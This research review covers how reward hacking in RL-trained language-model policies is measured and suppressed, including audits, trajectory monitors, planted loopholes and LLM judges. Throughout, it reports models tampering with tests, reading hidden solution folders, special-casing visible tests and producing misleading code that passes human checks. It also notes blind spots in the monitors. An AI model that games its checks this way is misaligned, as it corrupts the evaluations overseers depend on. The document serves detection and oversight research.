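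Auditors who concentrate on suspicious passes can still get an unbiased estimate if they choose passes at random with known probabilities and weight each hack by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 passes. The auditors check all 100 and find 80 hacks, then check a random 100 of the other 900 and find five. Each of those five represents nine passes, so the estimated total is 80 + 45 = 125 hacks, or 12.5% of passes. Dividing the 85 hacks found by the 200 passes checked would give 42.5%, while counting only the flagged hacks would give 8%.

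Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate how changes to the policy affect hacking. The weighting works only if every pass has some chance of being selected for audit. If auditors never check unflagged passes, no weighting can account for the hacks among them.

### Using audits to train the policy

Developers can also use audit results to discourage hacking during training. Moya and colleagues tried this with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and at least one wrong digit before it, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

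After preliminary training on examples that included hacks, 30.5% of the model's answers to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were hacks. Twenty rounds of GRPO raised the pass rate to 99.4% and lowered the share of correct answers to 2.2%. If a study had used this verifier as its gold standard, h would have been 97 points.

The researchers then repeated the training with audits. They used the audited hacks to estimate which changes to the policy made hacking more likely, and adjusted the policy in the opposite direction. They removed the part of this correction that would have changed the overall pass rate, so that correct answers would replace hacks. When they audited every pass, the policy ended with 97.2% correct answers. When each pass had a one-in-four chance of an audit, it ended with 95.2%, and the average number of audits per run fell from 293 to 72.

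*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get the most from a limited number of audits. Its experiments use the LeetCode environment, where a policy can replace its own tests, and Countdown-Code, where it can change the problem or the check. In both, the starting policies already hacked in about a quarter of their answers.

One method audits the groups with the fewest passes first, because GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16 answers, a hack that is the only pass has a reward 3.75 standard deviations above the group's average. If the hack is one of 12 passes, its reward is only 0.56 standard deviations above the average.

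The method also changes the reward for a hack that an audit catches. In the LeetCode environment, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose four of 16 answers are hacks, the other 12 fail, and an audit catches all four hacks. If the hacks then earned 0.5 like the failures, all 16 rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead gave caught hacks −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. The update then discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have reinforced them if the audit had missed them.

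The table shows how often policies hacked in the last ten of 40 training steps on LeetCode. Ranges cover three runs, and single figures come from one run.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Answers that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third, in random groups | −2.5 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| A third, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| A third, in the groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.0% to 0.2% |
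| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% |
| The eight groups with fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| The eight groups with fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% |

Choosing the right groups made no difference without the heavier penalty, which did little when the groups were random. Combining the two suppressed hacking and used about half as many audits as random selection did, because the budget was a share of all passes and there were fewer passes once hacking stopped. Auditing a fifth of passes this way still suppressed hacking, but auditing a tenth left it above 40% in both runs.

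These results come from short runs on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with a second check that was reliable and took little compute. They also suggest caution about the correction that Moya and colleagues used. In Countdown-Code, where Li and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters, the original correction ruined the policy within one step, and an adapted version left hacks at 64.8% of answers. Moya and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

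### Attempts that remain after successful hacks disappear

A policy can stop producing successful hacks and still produce hacking attempts. When Li and colleagues audited every LeetCode pass and gave caught hacks the ordinary failure reward, successful hacks made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of late answers in three runs, but 43.0%, 1.8% and 15.1% of answers replaced the tests. Many of these answers also solved the problem, so they passed the audit and received the full reward, and training kept reinforcing the replacement code. With the penalty of −2.5, successful hacks disappeared and at most 0.12% of answers replaced the tests.

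A study that measures h only on easy tasks can find a small value even when the policy almost always tries to hack. Li and colleagues tested the policies trained with random-group audits on 353 new problems, which they ranked by how often the starting policy had solved them. The policies tried to replace the tests in 94.0% of their answers to the hardest third and 98.6% of their answers to the easiest third. Successful hacks made up 31.8% of answers to the hardest problems but only 1.9% of answers to the easiest, because the policies usually solved the easy problems as well.

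### Why measurement needs separate audits

The audits that best suppress hacking give a poor estimate of how common it is. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, when the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of the passes in the groups that Li and colleagues targeted were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups. Treating the targeted audits as a random sample would have overstated q by 10 to 17 percentage points.

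Conversely, audits that give an unbiased estimate can be worse for training. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues also audited individual passes at random and enlarged each penalty to make up for unchecked hacks. On average, this gives the same update as auditing everything, but individual updates vary widely. Random auditing suppressed hacking, but the policies' solve rate on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than that of policies trained with the targeted audits.

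Like held-out tests, audits stop being an independent check once they affect the reward, and h then no longer reflects optimization against the reward model alone. Li and colleagues warn that if the stronger check has blind spots, training on it would push the policy toward them. To correct G, researchers should audit randomly chosen passes and keep the results out of the reward. If training already uses audits, researchers need a different check for the measurement.

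### What the Qwen team found in agents' trajectories

An audit of the final program can miss how the agent got it, because a correct patch looks the same whether the agent worked out the fix or downloaded it. A record of the agent's commands and network requests can show which one happened.

For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had an automated reviewer read the trajectories of a Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks. The team had already removed some known leaks and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. The table shows how often each behavior occurred and the pass rate of attempts that included it.

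| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Interfering with the code that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the expected grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking for a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
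| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that included tampering passed less often than average, while those in which the agent retrieved the solution passed more often. The team concludes that its precautions had reduced the advantage of tampering but hadn't stopped agents from looking for the solution. Differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern. For instance, well-known bugs may be easier to fix and also have solutions that are easier to find.

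In about 3.1% of all attempts, the policy retrieved the solution and passed. Correct retrieved fixes don't distort the exploitation gap, but the project's developers wrote that code, not the policy, and the reward model's accuracy may differ on it. Researchers may therefore want to report results with and without these attempts.

The team then used trajectory review in training. A monitor checked each trajectory against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix or searching for its identifier, and a match reduced the reward. Between rounds of training, another agent searched a selection of new trajectories for shortcuts missing from the list, and the team added those that recurred.

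Compared with an unmonitored run, flagged passes almost disappeared, and unflagged passes, which the team calls clean, rose from 40.2% to 60.5% of attempts. The share of all attempts that were flagged, including failures, fell from 37.76% to 1.31%, so the policy had largely stopped trying the shortcuts on the list.

The monitor that shaped the training also determined which passes counted as clean. If the policy had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't detect, passes that used it would have counted as clean. The reviewing agent might have found some of these shortcuts, but it concentrated on attempts that had passed or had triggered the monitor, so its findings don't give an unbiased estimate of the monitor's miss rate.

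Missed shortcuts would have to be common to explain the improvement. If all the clean passes in the unmonitored run were genuine and all the flagged ones undeserved, about a third of the monitored policy's clean passes would have to be undetected shortcuts to cancel the 20-point gain. Reviewers who had no part in the training could easily detect a share that large by auditing a random sample of 200 clean passes.

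### Planted loopholes that record their own use

Trajectory review depends on a person or a language model noticing the hack. People are too slow to read thousands of trajectories, and language models make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, by Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), avoids both problems by planting a loophole in the task and having the software record whenever an agent uses it. They first did this in text games. An agent could look through a set of files, and opening the one that contained the solution counted as a hack. In some games they also planted a bug that the agent could exploit.

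How often a model used one loophole did little to predict how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution in 56.3% of runs and exploited the bug in 32%.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin", where the agent could open them, and logged every read or write. They then ran five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings.

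With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

The log shows that an agent accessed the files, but not whether it meant to cheat. A note in the folder said the files were for validating the benchmark, but the version reprinted in the paper doesn't tell agents to stay out of the folder. In one run where the agent was given no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The log also doesn't show whether a pass was undeserved, because a copied reference solution is a correct program.

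The recorded rates are also lower bounds on all hacking, because an agent that cheats in some other way is recorded as honest. The same models hacked at very different rates on other benchmarks. Four of the five hacked on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where passing requires breaking the specification, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of these four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

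Researchers could also use planted loopholes to test a trajectory reviewer. If the log shows 100 uses and the reviewer finds 80, it misses about 20% of hacks of that kind. The reviewer would need to read whole trajectories, because when agents had only the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. Even a good result would not show how well the reviewer finds hacks that nobody anticipated.

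### When the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes

Expert audits are expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. EvilGenie's judges detected most of the known hacks. But in a study of reward model exploitation, it also matters which hacks the judge misses, because the reward model is usually a language model too and both may misjudge the same misleading code.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 submissions pass the tests, and 150 of those passes are wrong. The reward model accepts 100 of the 150, or 67%. A judge checks all 600 passes but finds only 100 of the 150 wrong ones, so it estimates q, the share of passes that are wrong, at 17% instead of 25%.

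If the judge's misses are independent of the reward model's, the judge finds about two thirds of the wrong programs that the reward model accepted and about two thirds of those it rejected. The reward model accepted about 67 of the 100 that the judge finds. The estimate of h is then too low, but the estimate of the reward model's error rate on wrong passes is correct. If all 50 of the judge's misses are instead programs that the reward model accepted, the reward model accepted only 50 of the 100 that the judge finds, and its error rate appears to be 50%. If the judge were the reward model itself, it would find only the 50 programs that the reward model had rejected, and the error rate would appear to be zero.

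Checking more passes doesn't correct this, because the judge makes the same mistakes in a larger sample. Researchers can reduce the overlap by giving the judge a different kind of evidence. In the Qwen Team's experiments with web pages, policies trained on judges that saw only code and screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of the page in use didn't have this weakness.

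A judge that can run code may not use that ability well. *The Verification Horizon* also tested an agent that evaluated whole software projects. The agent often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired a bug before grading the project, or excused a failed test because it considered the program's behavior acceptable. Better instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best version of a project from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%.

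The team decided which version was best by running the project's original tests. Agreement with tests is a reasonable measure for a general-purpose evaluator, but it can't show whether a judge is fit to audit those same tests, because a judge that made all the same errors as the tests would get a perfect score.

None of the studies described so far measures how often a judge and a learned reward model accept the same wrong programs. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest, with a grader and a reference panel that agreed because they used the same flawed rubric. To measure the overlap directly, researchers could have people check a random sample of the programs that both the judge and the reward model accepted. All the shared errors would be in that group, so an audit of only the cases where the two disagree would miss them.

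## Separating the two errors in studies of learned reward models

How much verifier hacking could have distorted a study of a learned reward model depends on whether the policy could see or change the gold, whether developers had trained the policy on test results, and whether researchers checked the gold independently. Undeserved passes make the reported gap too small, so when a study finds a large gap, the real one is usually at least as large. Studies that report a small gap or an improvement need closer checking.

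### A judge that accepts more and more wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained language models on their own judgments. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and then judged them, without seeing the dataset's answers at either step. Zhou then trained it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, which made answers like the accepted one more likely. The gold label was whether an answer's final number matched the dataset's, and it was not used in training.

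On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share of correct answers went from 0.209 to 0.202. Accuracy was low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. When models could reason and got 76% to 88% of the questions right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.13.

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. Zhou's identity for the gap is then

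P − T = (1 − T)a − Tr.

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones. The gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches 0.716 − 0.209. Training raised the share of wrong answers accepted to about 91% and the gap to 0.735. Even if the judge accepted every wrong answer, the gap couldn't exceed the share of answers that were wrong, which was about 0.80 here.

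Zhou doesn't consider a faulty gold standard, but the identity is arithmetic, so it also holds with G in place of T if a and r are measured against the recorded verdicts. A reported gap therefore can't exceed 1 − G. In the LeetCode experiment, where the policy replaced its own tests, G would have been about 0.93 and T was about 0.14. A study of a reward model on that policy could have reported a gap of at most 7 percentage points, although the true gap could have been as large as 86.

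To check that the judge was the cause, Zhou repeated the training using exact matching to choose the preferred answer. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap changed by less than 0.01. In the comparison run rewarded by the judge, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This control works well in mathematics because a policy that can only output a number cannot interfere with the comparison. If the reward had come from a gameable test suite instead, the control policy could have learned to hack it, and its recorded accuracy would have risen even if it solved no more problems.

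### The same kind of judge on code

Zhou also tested judges on LiveCodeBench, without training any model on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and judged each program by reading it. Unit tests that neither the policy nor the judge saw provided the gold labels. With one program per problem, the acceptance rate exceeded the pass rate by 0.20. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.588 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.669). The chosen programs passed the tests hardly more often (0.29 compared with 0.27).

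Verifier hacking can't explain this result, because undeserved passes would have narrowed the gap. If every pass had been undeserved, the real gap would have been about 0.88 instead of 0.59. Correct programs that failed the tests would have widened the gap, but they would have to make up 59% of the chosen programs to account for all of it. The policy also had little opportunity to hack the tests, since it wrote each program in one attempt without seeing them, and the selection didn't reward passing them. But Zhou didn't audit the programs, so any errors in the tests would affect the estimated gap of 0.588.

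The code experiment also measured how often different judges make the same mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 25.7%. All three accepted 16.4% of them, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent. A researcher who used one of these models to audit another would miss many of its errors. These judges are general-purpose models following instructions, so the overlap could differ for a reward model trained on test results.

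Keeping a judge out of the reward doesn't make it independent either. Zhou trained a policy on the mathematics questions to satisfy three judges from different model families at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge not used in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou had more success by making the judge write its own answer before assessing the policy's. On mathematics, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt told it to recompute the answer. On code, this method reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap with 16 candidates from 0.378 to 0.227. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. A language model used for audits should therefore be able to solve the tasks it audits.

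### Reward models that fail only on code

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 learned reward models on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and the programming tasks of MBPP+. They used PPE, a public dataset that contains 32 answers to each prompt from each of four language models, with each answer labeled as correct or incorrect.

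Best-of-N selection depends mainly on how a reward model treats its highest-scored answers. Let Q(u) be the share of correct answers at score quantile u, where u = 1 is the top. The chance that the selected answer is correct is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The factor N u^(N−1) gives more weight to the top percentiles as N grows. With 64 candidates, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile, so a reward model can rank most answers well and still select badly.

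Gui and colleagues subtracted the share of correct answers among all 32 from the share among the four that the reward model scored highest. A negative result means that the four top-scored answers were correct less often than a random choice would be. The result was negative for six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. All six were on MBPP+, and they ranged from −0.014 for Eurus-7B to −0.157 for Starling-7B. With Starling-7B, the highest-scored of the 32 answers was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. In a separate experiment, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to mathematics questions, and none showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

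Reward models may simply be worse at judging code, but code is also where the gold comes from tests. Gui and colleagues reused PPE's labels and report no check of them. Applying G = T + h − f to the four top-scored answers and to all 32 gives

measured difference = true difference + (h_top − h_all) − (f_top − f_all).

There are therefore two ways that errors in the gold labels can make a good reward model appear to fail. Correct programs that fail the tests may be more common among the top four. Alternatively, wrong programs that pass may be less common there because the reward model has rightly given them low scores, so their passes raise the overall average but not the average of the top four.

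Zhang's audit gives a rough idea of how large the first effect could be. The disputed passes that Zhang didn't confirm as wrong made up about 4.6% of all programs, so the extra MBPP+ tests wrongly rejected at most about that share. If the PPE answers are similar, Eurus-7B's result would disappear if wrongly rejected programs were only 1.4 percentage points more common among the top four than overall. For Starling-7B's result to disappear, the tests would need to have wrongly rejected about 20% of the top-scored programs, more than four times the average. Errors in the gold might explain the smallest failures, but probably not the largest.

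The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the difference was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Both sets of programs were written for MBPP+ tasks, so faulty tests could explain the reversal only if they affected the two sets very differently.

Among programs that failed the tests, the top-scored ones were about 13% longer than the rest and more often defined the requested function and included a description of it. This suggests that the reward models favored polished code. But a correct program that fails a faulty test might also look polished, so someone would have to audit the top-scored failures to find out how many are wrong.

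### A reward model trained and tested with the same kind of gold

In the SWE-RM study, Shum and colleagues trained agents with a learned reward model and then scored them with tests. They compared agents rewarded by the reward model alone, by tests alone and by both. A fourth agent trained on a poorly calibrated reward model. Besides SWE-bench Verified, where the mixed reward had a three-point advantage over tests alone, they report the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks:

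| Training reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Tests could have influenced even the agent that received no reward from them, because test results supplied the labels for the reward model's roughly 100,000 training examples. Shum and colleagues knew that some labels would be wrong, so they removed tasks that no attempt had passed, which often have over-strict tests, and expected the large dataset to average out the remaining errors. But this filter keeps tasks with weak or gameable tests, because attempts do pass them, and averaging doesn't remove the error if the same kind of wrong program passes every time.

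One of their sources was SWE-smith. Rajan ran 873 attempts from that collection, and 19.4% passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the official fix on a case the task describes. Some of those patches may still be correct.

The final agents worked on benchmark tasks outside the training data, so they couldn't have memorized those tests during this training. They could still have carried over habits, such as writing code for the cases a test is likely to check. Shum and colleagues don't report an independent audit or say whether the final grading was isolated. They also don't compare the reward model's scores for the final agents with the test results, so P − G is unknown.

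The agent trained on the reward model alone improved quickly and then leveled off. Shum and colleagues suggest that inaccuracies in the reward model limited its improvement. Alternatively, this agent may have had less incentive to obtain undeserved passes, so its recorded score contained fewer of them. On the four other benchmarks, it finished within 1.3 points of the agent trained on tests alone, so a small difference in h between the two could mean that the lower-scoring agent is really better.

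The evidence that the poorly calibrated reward model did harm is easier to trust. The agent trained with it finished 8 to 15 points behind the agent trained on tests. Verifier hacking could explain the whole gap only if between 37% and 50% of the test-trained agent's passes were undeserved.

### Programs that passed people's tests

An earlier experiment shows why human review isn't automatically a reliable gold standard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. (A different Wen led *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they imitated these checks by rewarding the model for passing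 the two simplest APPS tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Ten students with programming experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after.

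Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a student had written, although the model had never seen those tests. The initial model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. Wen and colleagues print one example in which the trained model's program passed every student test. The caption gives pass rates on the original APPS tests of 26.8% for the trained model and 58.3% for the initial one. These figures probably describe that one problem, since overall correctness hardly changed.

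Fixed tests supplied the reward, so the experiment doesn't measure exploitation of a learned reward model on code. Two of the gold tests were also used in the reward, which weakly exposed the policy to its gold, but the policy also had to pass about 32 other tests to count as correct.

Training on simple tests produced programs that also passed simple tests written by other people, so held-out tests of the same kind would have missed many of the errors, as would audits by reviewers who rely on a few quick tests. The trained programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which made the students more dependent on testing.

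In another experiment, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for passing the full gold tests. The policy gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. As in Zhou's control, this suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### A gold that the policy can't reach

Arunkumar and colleagues removed doubts about the true score by using access-control rules that a program can check exhaustively. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the policy has to name the features that caused the request to be allowed or blocked. The true score rewards naming features that belong to the smallest sets sufficient to determine the decision, and penalizes naming any others.

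The flawed reward checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. A policy can meet that test by naming nearly every feature, and one late explanation named eight when only three mattered. The flawed reward could therefore reach 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Policies trained on the true score instead reached 0.838 and 0.905. The policy trained on the flawed reward couldn't change how the true score was calculated, and the true score didn't influence its training.

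Most of the flawed rewards in the study were formulas, but in one run a language model decided which features each explanation named. The policy trained in that run finished with a true score of 0.865, close to the 0.871 average for policies trained on the exact reward. A small gap between a learned judge's scores and test results could mean either that the policy didn't exploit the judge or that it gamed both the judge and the tests. Because the true score here was exact, the result is much stronger evidence that the policy didn't exploit the judge, although it comes from a single run.

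The method can provide this certainty only for rules over a limited set of categories. The main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters, and even a second implementation of the same task didn't reproduce the size of the effect. In the original experiments, the flawed reward lowered the final true score by 0.218 relative to training on the exact reward. In ten repeats with different software and models, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096. Researchers therefore can't use the study to predict how much exploitation will occur in programming.

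The gold standard also depends on how Arunkumar and colleagues define a good explanation. When they applied the policies to real access-control rules, the policy that padded its explanations had the highest overall score, 0.779, even though its precision tied for the lowest. A simple program identifies which features an explanation names, and they checked that program with a language model, not with people.

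### What each study is missing

The table compares these studies with three of the training experiments from earlier sections.

| Study | Learned reward | Tests the policy could game | Check on the gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, code | Yes, a judge | Unlikely | None |
| Gui and colleagues, code | Yes | Unlikely | None reported |
| Shum and colleagues | Yes | Possibly | None reported |
| Wen and colleagues, code | No | Yes, two simple tests | Full set of tests |
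| Arunkumar and colleagues | In one run | No tests | Exact by construction |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Yes | Stricter grader |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | Stronger verifier |
| *The Verification Horizon*, software tasks | No | Yes | Trajectory monitor |

None of these studies combines a learned reward model, an independent measure of correctness and tests that the policy can game, and no other published study appears to. Shum and colleagues came close, because their agents trained on a learned reward and could have carried test-gaming habits into the evaluation, but they had no independent measure. Even an independent measure depends on assumptions. Li and colleagues, for instance, assume that the stronger verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy.

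### A layered measurement

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the grader's errors from the rubric's by changing one part of the grading at a time. Researchers could do the same for code by applying a series of stricter checks to a fixed set of submissions.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submissions, 600 pass the open grader. An isolated grader running the same tests passes 480 of them. Of those, 410 also pass held-out tests, and a full audit finds that 400 are correct. The reward model accepts 700 of the 1,000 submissions.

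| Check | Passes | Drop from the previous check | Likely reason for the drop | Gap with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grader | 0.60 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Isolated grader | 0.48 | 0.12 | Tampering | 0.22 |
| Held-out tests | 0.41 | 0.07 | Special-casing | 0.29 |
| Full audit | 0.40 | 0.01 | Remaining weak tests | 0.30 |

The study should compare the reward model with 0.40, which gives a gap three times as large as the open grader suggests.

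The researchers can also break down the reward model's own errors. Suppose it accepts these submissions:

| Submissions | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 380 |
| Passed by tampering | 120 | 110 |
| Passed by special-casing | 70 | 60 |
| Passed because of weak tests | 10 | 10 |
| Failed the open grader | 400 | 140 |

According to the open grader, the reward model accepts 140 of 400 wrong programs, or 35%. The audit shows that it accepts 320 of 600, or 53%. Zhou's identity gives the correct gap for each set of labels: 0.40 × 0.35 − 0.60 × 0.067 = 0.10 with the open grader's labels, and 0.60 × 0.533 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.30 with the audited labels. The reward model accepts 180 of the 200 wrong programs that pass the open grader, so the reward model and the open grader fail on many of the same programs.

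This attribution depends on several assumptions:

- Each check grades the same files, and the isolated grader runs the same tests as the open one.
- No check rejects correct programs. If 20 of the 400 programs that failed the open grader are correct, for example, T is 0.42 and the gap is 0.28.
- Every program that only the held-out tests catch is special-cased. In practice, some will contain honest mistakes. If reviewers find that 30 of the 70 do, special-casing accounts for 0.04 and weak tests for 0.04.
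- The audit is more reliable than the tests and doesn't share the reward model's blind spots. Neither ten-minute human reviews nor a judge that merely reads the code would be good enough.
- The isolated results, held-out tests and audits don't influence training or the choice of a checkpoint.

The order of the checks changes the attribution but not the final pass rate. Suppose that 50 of the 120 tampered submissions edited the visible tests and the other 70 forced a success code. If researchers run the held-out tests in the open environment first, the 50 fail because their edits don't affect the new tests. The 70 special-cased programs also fail. The 70 submissions that force a success code still pass, and fail only when the researchers isolate the grader. The pass rate still falls from 0.60 to 0.41, but the researchers would attribute 0.12 of the drop to special-casing and 0.07 to tampering,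 the reverse of the original result.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by running both the visible and the held-out tests in both environments. The four results for each submission show whether exposing it takes isolation, new tests, or just either one. A program that forces a success code fails only in isolation, whereas one that edits the visible tests also fails the held-out tests in the open environment. Some submissions combine methods. A program that hard-codes the visible answers and also forces a success code passes the visible tests in isolation, so the first table would count it as special-casing. Researchers would have to read the code to find the tampering too.

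With 1,000 independent submissions, the final pass rate of 0.40 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, and the 0.01 for weak tests has a margin of about 0.006. Auditing only a random sample would widen these margins.

### Comparing three training rewards

The layered measurement shows how large each error is in one set of submissions. To find the causes of the errors, researchers could train three copies of the same starting policy: one on the reward model, one on the tests and one on both, as Shum and colleagues did. They would then apply every check to the three trained policies and the starting policy. A frozen copy of the reward model would score all the submissions, including those from the policy trained only on the tests.

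These invented results show how the comparison could change a conclusion:

| Training reward | P | G | T | Reported gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Reward model | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Tests | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Adding tests to the reward barely changes the real gap. The reported gap falls from 0.40 to 0.10, which wrongly suggests that the tests nearly eliminate exploitation. The policy trained on both rewards is somewhat better than the one trained on the reward model alone, but most of the increase in its pass rate comes from passing tests without solving the tasks. It also has the highest recorded score, although the policy trained only on tests solves more tasks.

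The runs need similar amounts of optimization, because a policy that has changed less has had less opportunity to exploit anything. Gao and colleagues' distance d is one way to compare the amounts. Each reward also needs several runs, because with only one, chance alone could make one reward look safe and another dangerous. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

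If undeserved passes increase even in the policy trained only on the reward model, faulty labels in the reward model's training data may be the cause. To test this, researchers could audit and correct the labels, retrain the reward model and repeat the run from the same starting policy. If h then stays at its starting level, the faulty labels probably caused the increase.
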